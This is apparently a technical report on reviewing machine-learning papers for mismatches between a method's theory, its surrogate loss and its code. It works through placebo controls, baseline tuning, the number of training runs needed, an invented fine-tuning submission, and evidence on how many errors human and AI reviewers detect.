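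Later work found a mismatch that more data can't remove. *Cliff Diving* (2022), which plots reward surfaces for standard tasks, cites a proof by Nota and Thomas that the usual discounted policy gradient is not the gradient of any function. Suppose a policy continues past its first step with probability p, then succeeds with probability q and earns a reward of 1. With a discount factor γ, a reward one step away counts γ times as much, so the expected discounted reward is γpq. Its slope is γq with respect to p and γp with respect to q. Standard code discounts each reward from the moment of the decision it is evaluating, so it uses the correct slope γq for p but uses p instead of γp for q. If the code's two slopes came from one function, the first would have to change with q as fast as the second changes with p. These rates are γ and 1, so no such function exists unless γ = 1.

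*Cliff Diving* avoids the problem by plotting rewards without a discount. Language-model training often sets γ to 1, which also removes this fault. Other mismatches can remain, and developers can look for them by moving the model's weights different distances along a proposed update. At each distance, they sample new responses and compare the average reward, minus the KL penalty, with the surrogate's prediction. If the surrogate keeps rising after the measured objective starts to fall, the update is too large for the surrogate to be reliable.

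### Randomizing the network

Researchers can run a placebo test even if nobody can compute the target. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues ran one on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly influenced an image classifier's output. When they replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, some methods produced nearly the same maps as before, so those maps could not have depended much on what the network had learned.

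*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a language model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. To score a feature, researchers have one language model describe the text on which the feature is active, then check whether a model can use the description to recognize other text that activates the feature. A high score is supposed to mean that the autoencoder has found a concept that the model being studied uses.

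Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies kept the mean and variance of each original weight matrix, so their weights had the same scale as the trained model's. The scores for random and trained models were often similar, especially for the larger models. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random input vector each time a word occurred. Its score fell almost to chance, which shows that the score can detect a complete lack of structure.

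A different measurement did separate the trained model from the random ones. Features in the random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, while those in the trained model responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. A feature that is active only on the word "cat" is easy to describe, so it can score well without any learning. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, which random networks largely preserve. If so, the autoencoders may be describing the random networks correctly. The experiment shows that a high score is not enough to establish that the model learned the features, but it doesn't show that features found in trained models are meaningless.

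*SAEBench* (2025) found larger differences with other measures. On Pythia-1B, autoencoders for the trained model did much better than those for a random model on most measures that use labeled data, but only slightly better on automatic descriptions. Part of this advantage comes from the models rather than the autoencoders. The sparse-probing test predicts labels from a few features, but a classifier given the full activations was right 94% of the time with the trained model and 84% with the random one. The random model scored higher on targeted probe perturbation, so a good score on that measure is weak evidence of learning.

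*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) randomizes the autoencoder instead of the language model's weights. Each of its three baselines uses fixed random values for either the features' directions or their activation pattern.

| Measure | Trained autoencoder | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

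Researchers can use a random language model to test whether the score depends on anything the model learned, and a random autoencoder to test whether training the autoencoder adds anything to the information already in the activations. By these three measures, training the autoencoder adds little.

### Shuffling a matrix of meanings

A current alignment method shows how to design such a test for a training loss. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* replaces the KL penalty with one based on Wasserstein distance because KL doesn't account for the meaning of words. Suppose the reference policy answers "cat", one trained policy answers "kitten" and another answers "table", each with certainty. The reverse KL is infinite for both trained policies. The Wasserstein distance is the distance between the trained policy's word and "cat", so it is smaller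 for "kitten" than for "table".

The method, Wasserstein Policy Regularization (WPR), takes these distances from a cost matrix. Each entry is the Euclidean distance between the embeddings of two tokens in the model before reinforcement learning. Computing exact transport over the whole vocabulary at every token would take too long, so WPR makes several substitutions in the calculation.

| Replacement | Label |
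|---|---|
| Smooth the transport problem, with λ = 100 | Limit, exact as λ grows |
| Keep each token's 512 nearest neighbours and treat all others as infinitely far away | Heuristic |
| Keep the 128 likeliest tokens of each policy and the sampled token, and merge the rest | Heuristic |
| Stop the Sinkhorn algorithm after at most 10 rounds for summaries or 50 for dialogue | Limit |
| Subtract β · φ(y) from the reward, where φ(y) is the algorithm's price for token y | Correct gradient if the algorithm has converged |

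In tests with Gemma-2B, GPT-4 rated WPR's summaries better than those of a model trained with the reverse KL in 60.8% of comparisons, and its dialogue responses better in 61.6%. Na and colleagues then varied the settings for summaries.

| Change | Win rate against reverse KL |
|---|---|
| None | 60.8% |
| Cosine distances instead of Euclidean | 64.4% |
| Distances from the larger Gemma-7B | 55.6% |
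| 256 neighbours instead of 512 | 57.2% |
| 64 likeliest tokens instead of 128 | 52.8% |
| λ = 10 | 55.2% |
| λ = 50 | 56.4% |
| λ = 200 | 61.2% |
| 5 rounds instead of 10 | 32.8% |
| 30 rounds instead of 10 | 53.6% |

Every row uses a matrix that contains real information about meaning, so the table can't show whether that information is necessary. A placebo would use a shuffled matrix. The simplest way to make one is to randomly permute the vocabulary and give each pair of tokens the distance between the two tokens they map to. "Cat" might then be close to "table" and far from "kitten". The matrix keeps its zeros on the diagonal, its symmetry and its full set of distances. Shuffling the entries one by one would destroy some of these properties along with the information about meaning, and researchers could not tell which change affected the results.

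The experiment needs at least three groups: the reverse KL, WPR with the real matrix, and WPR with the shuffled one.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The real matrix wins, and the shuffled one does no better than KL | The meanings produce the gain |
| Both matrices beat KL by the same amount | Another part of the method produces the gain |
| Both beat KL, the real matrix by more | The meanings produce part of the gain |
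| The real matrix equals KL, and the shuffled one does worse | Wrong distances do harm, but the right ones bring no benefit |

Without the KL group, the first and last rows would look the same.

The permutation is also flawed because the shuffled matrix would allow much less transport, which could change the average penalty. Tokens that could replace each other in a sentence are often neighbours in the real matrix, but they rarely would be after shuffling. Gemma has about 256,000 tokens, so 512 random neighbours include any given token only 0.2% of the time. Among the at most 258 tokens that WPR uses at each step, a token would have about half a neighbour on average. Researchers can reduce this problem by shuffling only among tokens that often appear together as candidates, and by choosing β again to keep the average penalty the same.

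### Does the real matrix have any effect?

The published settings give a reason to run a further control. The Sinkhorn algorithm uses each distance only through e^(−λ · distance). In WPR's models, the ten likeliest next tokens were about 3.6 apart on average. With λ = 100, this gives e^(−360), or about 10^(−156), which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Unless the code rescales the distances, the algorithm can move probability only between tokens less than about 1.03 apart.

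If no tokens were that close, the algorithm could not converge. Each round would simply add the log-ratio to the total once more. After ten rounds, φ(y) would be

(9 · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + log π(y)) / 100.

With WPR's β of 0.05 for summaries, the log-ratio would have a coefficient of 0.05 × 9/100 = 0.0045. The reverse-KL baseline used 0.005. WPR would then be almost the same penalty, plus a small bonus for less likely tokens. (This follows the sign in the paper's derivation; its statement of the result has the opposite sign, which would reward the policy for moving away from the reference.)

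The evidence is mixed on how much the distance matrix contributed. The Wasserstein and KL penalties had a correlation of 0.917 during training. But if β stayed the same, using 5 rounds or setting λ to 200 would give nearly equal coefficients (0.0020 and 0.00225), and the win rates were 32.8% and 61.2%. Na and colleagues also report that the Wasserstein penalty agreed better than KL with an independent measure of similarity between responses, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.02 in dialogue. Running the same code with every distance between different tokens set to infinity would measure how much the matrix contributes.

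The same design suits other methods that rely on meaning, including SA-DPO. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) describes a method for removing harmful examples from a user's training data. It learns a weight for each example by transport, moving the weighted data closer to a small safe set and further from a harmful one. It measures how far apart two examples are by the cosine distance between a frozen model's representations of them. If researchers shuffled the representations among the user's examples, the method would produce the same set of weights but assign them at random. Keeping the examples with the largest weights would then amount to choosing a random subset, so a random subset of the same size is a placebo that needs little compute.

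A second placebo is to train on the selected examples with equal weights. The formulas also predict this result: it should give almost the same model, unless a few examples have most of the learned weight. The method multiplies each selected example's loss by a number proportional to e^w, where w is its learned weight. All the learned weights add up to one, so with thousands of examples most are tiny. Weights of 0.01 and 0.0001 differ by a factor of 100, but e^0.01 and e^0.0001 differ by only 1%.

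### Giving the baseline the same chances

Even a successful placebo test doesn't show that a method is better than a simpler one. Stanczuk and colleagues cite a large comparison by Lucic and colleagues, who trained seven types of GAN on four image datasets, with 100 random configurations for each type. No loss was consistently best, and with the right configuration the original GAN came close to the Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty. The Wasserstein GAN's early advantage may have come from a lucky choice of configuration.

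The limit on the critic's slope may also explain some of the improvement. Stanczuk and colleagues gave both the original GAN and the Wasserstein GAN a critic whose slope can't exceed 1. Both improved on a simple problem with eight clusters, although the theory behind the original GAN gives no reason for such a limit. The limit was introduced to make the Wasserstein distance correct, but it seems to help for a different reason, so a fair baseline should include it.

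Na and colleagues rightly tried the same eight values of β for every penalty, but WPR also has λ, two truncation settings and a number of rounds that differs between the two tasks. Trying more configurations tends to raise the best score even if none is better than the others. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The best of 8 equally good configurations is expected to score 0.85 points above the mean, and the best of 16 is expected to score 1.06 points above it, a gain of 0.2 points from the extra attempts alone.

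The paper's other baselines, which use penalties such as the forward KL, may be weaker than they should be. The paper's formula includes each penalty in the reward. If the reinforcement-learning algorithm treats the penalty as a fixed number, as it does with ordinary rewards, then of the three penalties in the next table, only the reverse KL gets the right gradient. The table uses the earlier two-response example (0.8 and 0.2 against 0.5 each).

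| Penalty | True gradient | Gradient when placed in the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Forward KL | 0.30 | −0.41 |
| Total variation | 0.16 | −0.09 |

The last two would push this policy away from the reference. They won only 4% and 5% of summary comparisons against the reverse KL. Na and colleagues attribute such failures to exploding probability ratios, but the placement of the penalty could also be responsible. WPR avoids this placement error because, once the Sinkhorn algorithm has converged, φ is the gradient of the smoothed distance with respect to the policy's probabilities.

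Despite this, some of the simpler penalties nearly matched WPR on MT-Bench. WPR scored 4.27 and the reverse KL 4.00, while the forward KL scored 4.25 and the α-divergence 4.26. Neither the forward KL nor the α-divergence uses semantic information, so knowledge of word meanings can't be necessary for most of WPR's gain over the reverse KL.

### How many training runs a comparison needs

Two runs of the same method usually give different scores, because the random seed changes the order of the data and the sampled responses. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the gain that researchers want to detect, the number of runs needed for each method is about

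n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · (σ/δ)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the gain is 1 point, roughly what dropping LeJEPA's independence requirement added to accuracy, and σ is 0.6, then n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.36 = 5.6. Each method therefore needs about six runs, or seven if researchers estimate σ from the same runs. Halving the gain to 0.5 points raises the number of runs per method to 23.

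Many comparisons use a single run of each method. With a run-to-run standard deviation of σ = 0.6 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.85 points. Two equally good methods would then differ by at least 1 point about 24% of the time.

Using too few runs is especially misleading in a placebo test, because the surprising result there is that two methods perform equally well. With three runs each, researchers would miss a real 1-point gain about half the time, even if they knew σ. To conclude that the structure makes no difference, they need a confidence interval for the difference that excludes any gain large enough to matter.

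The error margins in a table may not include variation between training runs. In *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, they come from five rounds of 50 prompts, all answered by the same trained models. The paper reports no repeated training, and the example commands in its public code use one seed. A 60.8% win rate over 250 comparisons has a margin of error of about 6 points, so this WPR model very probably beat this KL model, but that margin doesn't show whether a second pair of training runs would give the same result. With Gemma-7B, WPR won 53.2% of comparisons, which is too close to 50% to distinguish with 250 comparisons.

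The shuffled-matrix experiment would need more data than this. If the real matrix won 60% of comparisons with KL and the shuffled one 55%, detecting the difference would take about 1,500 comparisons for each matrix. These should cover several training runs, because judging more answers from one model doesn't reduce the variation between seeds.

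## Reviewing a paper for such gaps

A reviewer often has only an afternoon for a paper and seldom has enough computing power for repeated training runs. Most of the gaps in the previous sections take much less time and computing to find. The table lists the eight checks in order of effort, each with a question for the authors and an answer that would settle it.

| Time | Check | Question for the authors | Answer that settles it |
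|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Write out every step | Which is the last line that still depends on the property? | A derivation in which the formula in the code still depends on it |
| Minutes | Look for unwanted solutions | What else minimizes this loss? | A test with an added distractor, which training ignores |
| Minutes | Read the guarantee | Which models does it cover, and what error rate does it allow at your final loss? | The bound at that loss, or a measured error rate |
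| Hours | Compare paired inputs | How much does the loss change if only the property changes? | A change larger than the spread among controls |
| Hours | Search small cases exhaustively | Does the closed form agree with brute force? | Agreement on a coarse grid that includes ties |
| Hours | Drop an assumption | What happens if the model can't represent the optimum? | A small problem in which the result stays close to the direct solution |
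| Hours | Test the gradient | Does your software's gradient equal the exact one? | A match on a tiny vocabulary |
| Days | Run a placebo and a tuned baseline | Does the gain survive if you destroy the structure? | Results for all versions over several seeds |

The quick checks come first because they also show which longer test is worth running. The reviewer should search small cases if the derivation relies on a closed form, run the gradient test if the code estimates a penalty from samples, and use paired inputs if a step is labeled as a heuristic.

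The reviewer should ask for a number or a line of code. For example, the answer to "What is the loss after you shuffle the pairs?" could prove either the reviewer or the paper wrong, while a reply to "Please discuss the limitations of slicing" can be courteous without settling anything.

### An invented submission

The following submission is invented. It describes a way to fine-tune a language model on new tasks without weakening its refusals of harmful requests. The method represents each prompt as a vector of 4,096 numbers. Half are an embedding of the prompt from a frozen encoder. The other half, the "safety representation", are activations from a layer where the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. At each training step, the method compares 256 vectors from the model in training with 256 from the original model. The two sets use different prompts from the same dataset.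 The added loss is the sliced Wasserstein distance between the two sets, computed with 64 random slices.

According to the abstract, the method "matches the joint distribution of prompts and safety representations", so that each kind of prompt keeps its own representation. The fine-tuned model refuses 94% of harmful requests, compared with 81% without the added loss. The paper reports one training run with the added loss and one without it.

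**Objections from the text alone.** For any one set of 64 slices in 4,096 dimensions, infinitely many distributions have the same projections (see the section on one-dimensional and sliced distances), so even a loss of zero at one step would not establish a match. The abstract therefore claims too much. The evaluation leaves out harmless requests. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the reported measure, so the paper can't show that the right prompts kept the right representations. Finally, the paper reports only one run of each method, which gives little information about chance variation.

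A short calculation shows how weakly the loss depends on the pairing. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts average +5 and −5 along one direction in each half of the vector, with independent noise of variance 1 in every direction. A simple classifier would separate the two groups almost perfectly. Compare the original model with one in which the two groups have exchanged their safety representations, so that it complies with harmful requests and refuses harmless ones. The two models' representations are the point sets A and B from the first section, five times larger and embedded in 4,096 dimensions.

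The squared Wasserstein distance between the two models' vectors is about 79. Averaged over all slices, the squared sliced distance is only

4 · 5⁴ / (4,096 · 4,098) ≈ 0.00015.

With 64 slices, the loss between two batches from the *same* model varies by about 0.0018 between pairs of batches, so the effect of the exchange is about a twelfth of the noise.

Some objections can only be settled by reading the code. The calculation assumes that the code joins the two halves before projecting them. If it projects each half separately, the loss is the same for both models, because each half on its own has the same distribution in both. The reviewer should also check whether the code draws new slices at every step, since training on 64 fixed slices can converge to a distribution that matches only on those slices. The last thing to check is the relative scale of the halves. If the prompt embeddings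 were ten times smaller than assumed, the difference of 0.00015 would shrink to about a fiftieth of that.

It would be unfair to say that the method can't work because 64 is less than 4,096. Training draws new slices at every step, so it uses more than 4,096 of them within 65 steps. Noise also averages out, and after roughly 140 steps the average noise is about as large as the effect of the exchange. It would also be unfair to say that sliced distances in general ignore pairing, because a distance over all directions of the joined vector depends on it. The flattened batches that passed LeJEPA's test are a reason to run a similar test here, but they aren't evidence about this loss. A gap in the theory refutes only the paper's explanation of the improvement from 81% to 94%, not the improvement itself.

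The reviewer can therefore ask the authors three questions. The first is whether they project the joined vector and whether they draw new slices at each step, which they can answer in minutes. The second is how much the loss rises if they exchange the representations of harmful and harmless prompts, and how much it varies among ordinary batches. This takes about an hour to answer. The third is whether the refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests change if they shuffle the original model's representations among its prompts before computing the loss, which takes days of training to answer.

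### Three honest responses

If the answers confirm that the loss barely depends on the pairing, the authors can narrow the claim. They could write in the abstract that the method "discourages large changes in the overall distribution of safety representations", which the loss supports. The document-representation paper that used SIGReg narrowed its claim in this way. A caveat in the appendix isn't enough if the abstract still contains the claim of a match.

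They can also restore the property and state how much storage and computation that requires. Here, the fix could be to run the same prompts through both models and add the squared difference between each prompt's old and new representations to the loss, much as Cao and colleagues combined a sliced loss with a mean squared error. For 100,000 prompts, this takes only one pass of the original model over the data and about 410 MB of storage, at 2,048 two-byte numbers per prompt. However, the new term is stricter than the stated aim because it penalizes every change to a prompt's representation, including harmless ones that the new tasks may require.

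The last option is to show that the method didn't need the property. If training with shuffled pairs gives the same refusal rates, over enough runs to rule out a difference that matters, then the method didn't need the pairing and may still be useful. PolarReg did better after its developers dropped part of the original target. But the authors then have to withdraw their explanation and either give a new one or say that they don't have one.

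### How many errors human reviewers find

In a study reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, researchers inserted nine major errors into each of three papers and sent all three to 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine errors in the three papers, and training them had only small effects. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey, reports that reviewers in controlled trials generally find a quarter to a third of planted errors, and that reviewers of the same manuscript agree only weakly.

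If three reviewers each had an independent 30% chance of noticing an error, at least one of them would notice it 66% of the time. Real reviewers probably miss many of the same hard errors, so the true figure is likely lower. One reviewer's objection therefore deserves an answer even if the other two saw no problem.

Many mistakes also survive review in machine learning. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 papers from three leading venues. It flagged an average of 4.7 objective mistakes per paper, and 54% of them were mathematical. The average for NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. People examined 316 of the flags and confirmed 83%. Most of the mistakes were minor, but between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one that might affect how readers interpret or use the results.

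One of their examples closely resembles the gaps in this report. A proof about graph networks started from two graphs with the same pooled set of node representations and concluded that the representations also matched node by node. Equality of the pooled sets doesn't imply this, just as sorting two lists of log-ratios doesn't preserve which responses belong together.

### What language models find

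Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, edited papers so that their claims no longer followed from their results, for instance by presenting a correlation as a cause. The edits had no significant effect on the reviews generated by the systems of the time, though automatic reviewers have improved quickly.

By mid-2026 results were much better. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, and the best system found 71.6% of them. That system reads a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of definitions and claims, which raised detection of faulty reasoning from 36.8% with a single prompt to 68.4%. Pooling the findings of six models raised overall detection to 83.3%.

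In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 180 errors in 15 machine-learning preprints. GPT-5.5 with long, structured instructions found 81% of them, including 91% of the mathematical ones. But when the leading systems reviewed the unaltered preprints, 67% of their mathematical objections were judged false. That figure depends on the judge, which was the mathematics module of one of the systems under test. Even so, a reviewer should reproduce a suspected error on a small example before sending it to the authors.

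Tests on real errors give similar results. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested the tool on 29 known errors in proofs and equations from mathematics and computer science papers. The tool, which divides a paper into segments and spends more computation on the difficult ones, found 89.7% of the errors, while a single call to the same model found 55.2%.

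A system that scores well on mathematical errors may still miss a lost property. The planted mathematical errors, which include flipped signs and missing normalizing constants, make an equation wrong. In a paper with a surrogate gap, every equation may be right while the paper's description of them claims too much. The closest test is in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026), whose "story" category covers whether the evidence supports a paper's main claims. A system with separate stages for different kinds of error found 67% of the planted story errors, compared with 35% for a single prompt.

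Omissions are harder to find. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were deletions, such as a missing statement that the paper reported all its measures. When a surrogate loses a property, the paper often omits the sentence that would reveal it, such as "this step discards the pairing". A reviewer who uses a language model should therefore ask it to list what each step discards as well as to find mistakes.

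### Comparing the paper with the code

Some gaps appear only in the code. Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026), in *SciCoQA*, collected 92 real mismatches between papers and their code from GitHub issues and reproducibility studies, and 24% of them concerned the loss. The best models found 46.7% of all the mismatches. They had the most trouble when the paper omitted an important component of the code, since code is full of details that no paper needs to report.

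Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dude*, therefore searched for mismatches both from the paper to the code and from the code to the paper. In a first test, a single GPT-5.4 agent found 58.7% of the mismatches, and 92% of its reports were correct. Several agents searching both ways found 75%, but only 74% of their reports were correct. Liu and colleagues then added steps to filter out trivial differences, and the complete system did better than both.

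These tools compare the method in the paper with the one in the code. They would not flag the invented submission if the paper and the code both used 64 slices, so the reviewer still has to compare the formula with the abstract.

### Conference practice and a track for refutations

Baumgärtner and Gurevych note that checklists during review encourage authors to make their work reproducible, but reviewers have little time to read the code. The code that implements a surrogate loss may be only a few dozen lines, so authors can help by pointing reviewers to it.

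Conferences have tried different approaches to AI assistance. For its 2026 meeting, AAAI gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labeled AI review, without scores or a recommendation, alongside the human ones. Of the reviewers and committee members who answered a survey, 47% agreed that the AI review raised concerns a person would have struggled to find, and 49% agreed that it missed points a person would probably have noticed. STOC and ICML offered Google's tool to authors before submission. Of the 733 ICML authors who answered a survey, 35% said it had found theoretical errors that took more than an hour to fix. ICLR prohibited fully AI-generated reviews for 2026, but Jayaram and colleagues cite a Pangram study that classified 21% of that year's reviews as fully AI-generated.

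The largest machine-learning conferences generally have no process for correcting an error that gets past review. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, proposed a peer-reviewed track for refutations and critiques, in which the criticized paper's authors would take part in the review. They argue that finding and demonstrating a deep flaw takes longer than the few weeks reviewers have, and that critiques on blogs or social media carry little weight. A refutations track would draw on the same overworked reviewers, but the people submitting refutations would have had time to do the checks that take hours or days.

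One of their examples is an upper bound that researchers had treated as an equality. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n responses and a reward model picks the best. A widely used formula gives the KL divergence between the resulting policy and the original one as log n − (n − 1)/n. This is wrong for a model with only two possible responses, each with probability one half. With n = 2, the better response is picked 75% of the time, so the true divergence is 0.75 · log 1.5 + 0.25 · log 0.5 = 0.13, while the formula gives 0.19. At n = 100 the formula gives 3.6, although the true value cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69. The error is small when every response is improbable, as is often the case for long texts. Schaeffer and colleagues knew of nobody who had checked whether the correct values would change the results of studies that relied on the formula.

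### Decorative mathematics and machine-checked proofs

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) explains why such gaps can be hard to see. It criticizes "mathiness", economist Paul Romer's term for writing that mixes words and symbols without connecting them tightly. Lipton recalls an experienced colleague's advice that a paper needed more equations because they tend to convince reviewers of its technical depth. Steinhardt gives an example from one of his own papers, a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" that had little to do with the algorithm the paper proposed.

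A reviewer can check whether a paper depends on a theorem by imagining the theorem removed and asking what else would have to change. If the invented submission cited the Cramér–Wold theorem, removing the citation would leave the loss, the number of slices and the experiments unchanged. The theorem gives a reason to try slicing, but it concerns projections in every direction, so it doesn't support a claim about 64 slices.

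A machine-checked proof shows that a theorem is true as stated. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a small core program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones. The sorting rule behind sliced Gromov–Wasserstein is false, so no such proof of it could exist. Trying to write one would probably have exposed the faulty step years before the seven-point counterexample.

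Lean can check a proof, but not whether the formal statement is the one that matters. *Grading the Graders* (2026) makes this point about a method that checks language models' reasoning in Lean, where the core program verifies the proofs but the model chooses the statements and the cases they cover. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) documents statements in Lean test sets that don't express the intended mathematics. Language models caught most of these faults but also raised many false alarms. They were much less reliable at judging whether a formal version preserved the intended meaning than at finding explicit discrepancies, such as a wrong definition.

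DPO's closed form and the theorem that K1 averages to the reverse KL would both pass a check in Lean. But the closed form assumes more than real networks can do, and the K1 theorem doesn't cover the gradient.

A reviewer who receives a machine-checked proof can skip the proof and read the theorem statement. The theorem's assumptions may be impossible to satisfy, which would make it vacuously true, so the authors should also prove that at least one example satisfies them. The reviewer can then evaluate the theorem's formula and the training code on the same few random inputs and compare the values and gradients.
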